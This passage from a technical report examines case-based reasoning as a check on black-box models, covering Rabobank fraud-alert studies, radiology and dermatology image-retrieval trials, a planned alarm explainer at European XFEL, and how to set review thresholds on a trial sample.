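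To separate this effect from the benefit of the flags, researchers would need to compare three groups of reviewers given the same amount of time. One group could check randomly chosen answers, another the answers in which the model had the least confidence, and the third the answers that conflict with the case-based reasoner's. If only half of each group saw the retrieved cases, researchers could also tell whether the cases help reviewers once an answer has been flagged. The useful measure would be the number of errors left in the full set of answers, including correct answers that reviewers had changed to wrong ones.

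## Use at work: fraud alerts, medical images and machine monitoring

Most workplace evidence covers only part of the pairing between a case-based reasoner and a black-box model. A Dutch bank has tested past cases as a check on a fraud model, in simulations and with four analysts. Hospitals have tested searches for similar scans, mostly without an AI diagnosis next to them. A research centre near Hamburg plans to explain alarms with past cases but has not built that part yet. Only WM Nicol's document system appears to be in regular use, and it corrects a classifier's answers instead of flagging them.

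### Sorting fraud alerts at a Dutch bank

Weerts and colleagues worked with Rabobank on alerts from a fraud model. In the arrangement they studied, analysts inspect every transaction that the model marks as suspicious and no others, so the only errors they can catch are false alarms. A case base does not help them catch the frauds that the model misses, because they never see those transactions.

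An earlier study by the same researchers suggested that analysts did not make better decisions when they saw which features had produced an alert. This time, the researchers showed analysts similar past transactions with known outcomes. The system retrieves the *k* transactions most similar to the alert and plots them and the alert as points on a chart. Points that are closer together represent more similar transactions, and colours show which past transactions were fraudulent.

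The researchers compared four ways of measuring similarity. Three of them use SHAP, the method that divides a model's score among the input features.

| Distance measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature values | The recorded facts, such as the amount, all counting equally |
| Globally weighted values | The same facts, weighted by their average importance to the model |
| Locally weighted values | The same facts, weighted by their importance to the model for this alert |
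| SHAP values | How much each fact raised or lowered the model's score |

Suppose a model treats every transfer above 10,000 as suspicious and otherwise ignores the amount. Transfers of 9,900 and 10,100 are close by the first three measures but far apart in SHAP values, because only the larger one triggers the rule. Transfers of 10,100 and 50,000 have the same SHAP values if they match in other respects.

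A transaction's SHAP values add up to the difference between its score and the average score, so two transactions with the same SHAP values have the same score. If neighbours are chosen by how similar their SHAP values are, most of an alert's close neighbours are transactions the model would also have flagged. The share of real fraud among them shows how often the model has been right when it raised an alert for similar reasons. The model's confidence can't show this, because two alerts can both score 0.8 for quite different reasons.

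### One alert with mostly harmless neighbours

Suppose the model gives a payment of 12,000 to a new payee a fraud score of 0.82, and the system retrieves these five past alerts (all invented).

| Past alert | Distance | Weight (1 / distance) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit on a house | 0.10 | 10 | False alarm |
| Purchase of a used car | 0.20 | 5 | False alarm |
| Payment to a builder | 0.25 | 4 | False alarm |
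| Transfer to a fake investment firm | 0.50 | 2 | Fraud |
| Transfer by someone with a stolen password | 0.50 | 2 | Fraud |

Weerts and colleagues assume that an analyst gives closer neighbours more weight. They estimate the probability of fraud with the weighted average from the house-price example, replacing the prices with 1 for a fraud and 0 for a false alarm. The two frauds have a combined weight of 4 out of a total of 23, so the estimated probability is 0.17, far below the model's 0.82. An analyst who ignored the distances would get 2/5, or 0.40.

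By the review-cost rule, a payment with an estimate of 0.17 is still worth investigating if a missed fraud costs more than about six investigations. But the alert can move down the queue, and the investigator can use the retrieved cases to decide what to ask the customer first, such as whether they are buying a house or a car.

### The simulation and the four analysts

To test the method, the researchers split the data into training, test and production sets. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the training set, and put the training and test cases into the case base. The production set stood in for new transactions, and the researchers ranked the resulting alerts once by the formula and once by the model's confidence.

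Their measure was mean average precision, which is higher when real frauds are nearer the top of a ranking. For each real fraud, it takes the share of frauds among the alerts down to and including that one, and averages these shares. If the only two frauds are first and fourth in the queue, the result is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75.

The researchers tried values of *k* from 1 to 500 on the bank's data and three public data sets. The neighbours mostly gave a better ranking than the model's confidence on the bank's data and two of the public sets. On the third public set, on people's incomes, they did worse except for a narrow range of *k*. SHAP values were the best distance measure on all but one data set, and ignoring distance always gave the worst results.

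On the fraud data, the formula typically needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model's confidence. With a single neighbour, it can only give 0 or 1, so most alerts tie. One past case may be enough to explain an alert, but it's a poor basis for deciding which alerts to investigate first.

The simulated analyst also has an advantage over a real one, because the formula weighs up to 500 neighbours exactly. A real analyst has to judge them by eye on a flat chart, which can only approximate the distances between transactions with many features. The simulation therefore shows that the neighbours contain useful information, but not how much of it a real analyst would use.

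Four fraud analysts then tried the system in individual sessions. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated it an average of 5.64 for usefulness and 5.96 for ease of use. Their comments suggested that the chart showed what they already sensed about which fraud rules to trust. Weerts and colleagues therefore expect it to help most with alerts where analysts lack this intuition, for example after the bank has retrained its model. The researchers did not measure whether analysts made better or faster decisions, and they do not report any routine use.

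### Similar scans as a second opinion

Radiologists already use similar cases. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 33 of 46 respondents said that examples of similar patients help their decisions, 18 sometimes and 15 in most cases. Software can find such examples by comparing images, a technique called content-based image retrieval.

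*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested an image-retrieval tool at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The radiologist opens an MRI image that shows the lesion and clicks a button, and the tool displays confirmed cases of 77 diseases in order of similarity. Each of 36 radiologists diagnosed eight patients, four with the tool and four without it. They could use websites and reference works throughout.

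Accuracy was 63.2 per cent without the tool and 73.6 per cent with it, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Average reading time hardly changed (260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it).

Rumberger and colleagues also report a larger gain, from 55.9 per cent when readers used only the usual references to 70.6 per cent when they used only the tool. This comparison probably overstates the tool's benefit. Without the tool, readers looked nothing up for 30 per cent of cases, generally the ones they recognised at once, so they used the usual references for the harder cases. With the tool available, they looked something up for 92 per cent of cases, which must have included many easy ones. The same problem affects the reported 29 per cent saving in time. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences between patients and between readers, but it can't fully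 adjust for which patients a particular reader recognises.

With the tool, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 patients and fell for 9. For three of those 9, two out of three readers were right without the tool and none were right with it. With so few readings per patient, chance could explain some of these reversals, but so could misleading matches, which the study did not examine.

Studies differ widely on how much image retrieval improves the diagnosis of lung disease on CT scans. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) tested radiologists in training and found no significant improvement. Earlier studies by Choe, Haubold and Pogarell, each with colleagues, reported higher accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

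| Scans and readers | Without the tool | With the tool | Other references allowed without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye MRI, radiologists at the Charité | 63.2 | 73.6 | Yes |
| Lung CT, trainees, 2025 | 35.7 | 53.6 (not significant) | Yes |
| Lung CT, Choe | 46.1 | 60.9 | Yes |
| Lung CT, Haubold, residents | 18.4 | 33.6 | No |
| Lung CT, Pogarell, residents | 60.7 | 93.3 | No |
| Lung CT, Pogarell, students | 30.0 | 85.3 | No |

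Pogarell's very large gains come from comparing the tool with no help at all. In a hospital, the tool would replace a web search, so the studies that allowed other references are the better guide. The effect on time also varies. Haubold's readers took 22 per cent longer with the tool, though the difference fell to 7 per cent with practice, while readers in a study by Röhrich and colleagues were 31 per cent faster.

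### Similar images beside a network's diagnosis

None of the tools in the table shows a neural network's own diagnosis, so they give a second opinion on the doctor's judgement rather than on a black box. An older study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), compared the two kinds of help. Tschandl, Rinner and their colleagues asked 302 people, mostly dermatologists, to choose among seven diagnoses for skin lesions, first alone and then with one form of support from a network.

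People's accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent when they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, but it did not improve when they saw a set of similar images with known diagnoses. They took 16.5 seconds on average to answer with the images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images as the test went on.

This is compatible with the Charité result. The skin test used only seven categories, and most participants were specialists who probably knew what each looked like. At the Charité, 28 of the 36 radiologists had little or no experience with scans of the eye socket. *Mind the gap*, a 2026 review of image retrieval in radiology, also describes retrieval as especially helpful for rare or complex conditions.

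Tschandl and Rinner also altered the network's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The network's help, which had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, now lowered it by 6.3 and misled even experts. A check would be most valuable in such cases, but the researchers did not test whether people shown similar images would have noticed the error. Images found by the same network might not have helped, because the search could share the fault.

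Even a search that uses the network's own features can return any disease in the case base, while the network can only choose among the categories it learned in training. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) took networks trained on three kinds of skin lesion and tested them on a collection with eight. Searching with the networks' features roughly doubled mean average precision compared with the networks' own diagnoses, from 0.18 to 0.37 in one test and from 0.20 to 0.40 in another. A hospital could therefore add a new disease to the check by adding confirmed cases, without retraining the network.

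One small study suggests that similar cases can help doctors without making them complacent. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 16 readers were more accurate with similar cases than with highlighted regions of the image, and specialists benefited most.

All of these were experiments, though the Charité tool opens from ordinary hospital viewing software. In dermatology, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* reported in 2023 that doctors had not adopted the leading image-retrieval methods in routine consultations, partly because they couldn't see why the software rated two images as similar. So if a neural network chose the past case, showing that case lets people inspect only part of the process.

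### Explaining alarms at the European XFEL

The European XFEL, a research centre near Hamburg, produces intense X-ray pulses for experiments. Its control system has more than 10,000 components, and one wrong setting can waste an experiment because the beam may destroy the sample. Ajami's *AI Copilot for FEL Experiments*, a doctoral project presented in August 2026, describes plans for an assistant that detects unusual events and explains them to staff.

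The first detector learns the usual order of operators' actions. To move a motor, for example, an operator should set a new target position before giving the command to move. The detector estimates from past records how often each action follows another, and flags very improbable steps. If the move command came first in only 2 of 1,000 recorded procedures, the detector would flag that order.

Long procedures make the threshold harder to set. If each step has a probability of 0.9, a normal sequence of 10 steps has a probability of about 0.35, and one of 50 steps about 0.005. A fixed threshold on the probability of the whole sequence would flag long procedures for being long. Ajami lists threshold calibration for longer sequences as an unsolved problem.

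He plans to add a stronger detector and to explain its alarms with past cases. The system would find the most similar valid procedure and show the smallest change that would make the flagged one match it, such as adding a missing step. It would also retrieve old support tickets about similar faults, and a language model would use them to draft advice.

So far, Ajami has surveyed 65 staff, built a device that collects data and tested the simple detector. That test used artificial data that imitated people browsing a shopping website, partly because maintenance had paused experiments at the centre. The case-based explanations remain future work, so the project has no evidence yet about whether they help.

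The planned explanations would not check the alarms either. They could suggest a missing step even when the operator had a good reason to skip it. To find false alarms, the system would also need to retrieve past sequences that looked unusual but caused no harm. It would have to do this quickly, because several people in the survey said an alert could be useless if it came more than a few seconds or minutes late.

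### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A check based on past cases requires reliable records of how those cases turned out. The Charité team used only diagnoses confirmed by clinical assessment or tissue samples. In other fields, confirmation may take months. Suppose 100 bank customers have fallen for a new scam and 30 have reported it. If the bank records the other 70 payments as genuine, most of the past cases similar to the next victim's payment will be labelled genuine, and an analyst may dismiss a correct alert. The bank can avoid this by storing cases only once their outcomes are reliable, but the case base will then lack the newest scams.

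A bank often never learns whether a case was really money laundering. Weerts and colleagues suggest showing unverified cases in a different colour. This warns the analyst, but an automatic flag also needs a rule for these cases, such as leaving them out of the calculation.

The known outcomes are also a biased sample. If a bank investigates only the transactions that its model flags, any laundering that the model misses enters the records as ordinary business. A case-based reasoner then retrieves those records and agrees with the model, so the two systems have correlated errors. Investigating a random sample of unflagged transactions would reveal some of these errors, but it would take a lot of work. If one transaction in 1,000 involves laundering, investigators would have to examine about 1,000 to find one.

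### Upkeep, reviewers and privacy

Old cases become misleading as fraud schemes, prices and equipment change. Weerts and colleagues propose showing the age of each case or letting analysts filter by date. Deleting old cases is riskier, because the only example of a rare problem may be an old one. Duplicates can also mislead. If 15 of the 20 nearest transactions are the same customer's monthly payment, the chart shows 20 points but far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

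If the similarity measure uses SHAP values from the bank's fraud model, the bank has to recalculate them for every stored case each time it retrains the model. Weerts and colleagues say this can take a lot of computation. A measure that uses only the recorded facts avoids the recalculation.

The organisation also needs enough reviewers. At the pace of the Charité trial, a reader reviews about 14 scans an hour. A hospital that flagged 200 of its 1,000 daily scans would therefore need more than 14 hours of specialists' time each day. If reviewers can't keep up with the flags, they have to hurry or let answers wait, and either can cancel the benefit of the check.

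Showing a past case can reveal private information about another person. Rumberger and colleagues anonymised all their data, but removing names may not be enough when a disease is so rare that age and hospital could identify the patient. Removing more details makes the case less useful for comparison. A bank's analysts may be allowed to see other customers' transactions, but a customer who disputes a refusal is not, so the bank may be unable to show that customer the evidence behind its decision.

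### The work of building the reasoner

In *Challenges and Support Potentials in the Development of Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, Grewenig, Zeyen and colleagues surveyed researchers and developers in early 2026 about how difficult each step of building a case-based reasoner is for experts in a field, such as doctors, who have no experience of formalising their knowledge. Of the 22 respondents, 77 per cent rated capturing adaptation knowledge (the rules for adjusting an old solution to a new problem) as difficult, and 68 per cent said the same of designing similarity measures.

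Only 32 per cent thought it difficult to define which features a case should record. But when Grewenig and colleagues asked the 15 people who had built systems with such experts what was hardest about working together, the most common answer was finding a shared vocabulary. The survey was small, 16 of the respondents were academics, and it measured opinions about difficulty, not hours or costs.

A checking system can avoid some of this work. The bank's system and COBB use the outcomes of past cases without adapting them, so they need no adaptation rules. A neural network can also learn the similarity measure, as at the Charité. But if that network is the black box under review, the check is no longer independent of it.

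### Setting the threshold on a trial sample

Gates and colleagues propose a calibration phase, a trial on answers with known outcomes, which an operator can also use to choose the threshold. The case base should contain only cases from before the trial period. If the operator divides the cases at random instead, later payments from a scam could end up in the case base used to check the scam's first payment, and the check would look better than it is.

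The next step is to group the trial answers by solution distance and count the errors in each group. The table shows an invented trial of 2,000 answers, of which 100 were wrong.

| Solution distance | Answers | Errors | Reviews per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.30 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 240 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 400 | 15 | 27 |
| Below 0.05 | 1,200 | 10 | 120 |

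If an error costs as much as 15 reviews, the threshold should be 0.10. Lowering it to 0.05 would add 400 reviews and catch only one more error for every 27 of them, so those reviews would cost more than they saved. The overall average doesn't show this loss, because the full 800 reviews would catch 90 errors, or one for about every nine reviews.

At a threshold of 0.10, the system flags a fifth of all answers and catches 75 errors. If reviewers have time for only 8 per cent of answers, the threshold has to be 0.20, and the system catches 55 errors.

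The precision of an estimated catch rate depends more on the number of errors in the sample than on the number of answers. If a threshold catches 60 of 100 errors, its true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. If it catches 12 of 20, the range is roughly 40 to 80 per cent. Collecting 100 errors takes about 2,000 answers from a model that is wrong once in 20, and about 100,000 from one that is wrong once in 1,000.

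An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may have found one that happens to suit that sample. Testing it on a second, later sample gives a fairer estimate of how well it works. Reviewers should check some of the flagged answers in the second sample without knowing the outcomes, so that the operator can measure how many errors they correct.

After launch, the operator has to review a random sample of unflagged answers to find the errors that both systems miss. Even if all 300 answers in a sample are right, the true error rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as about 1 per cent.
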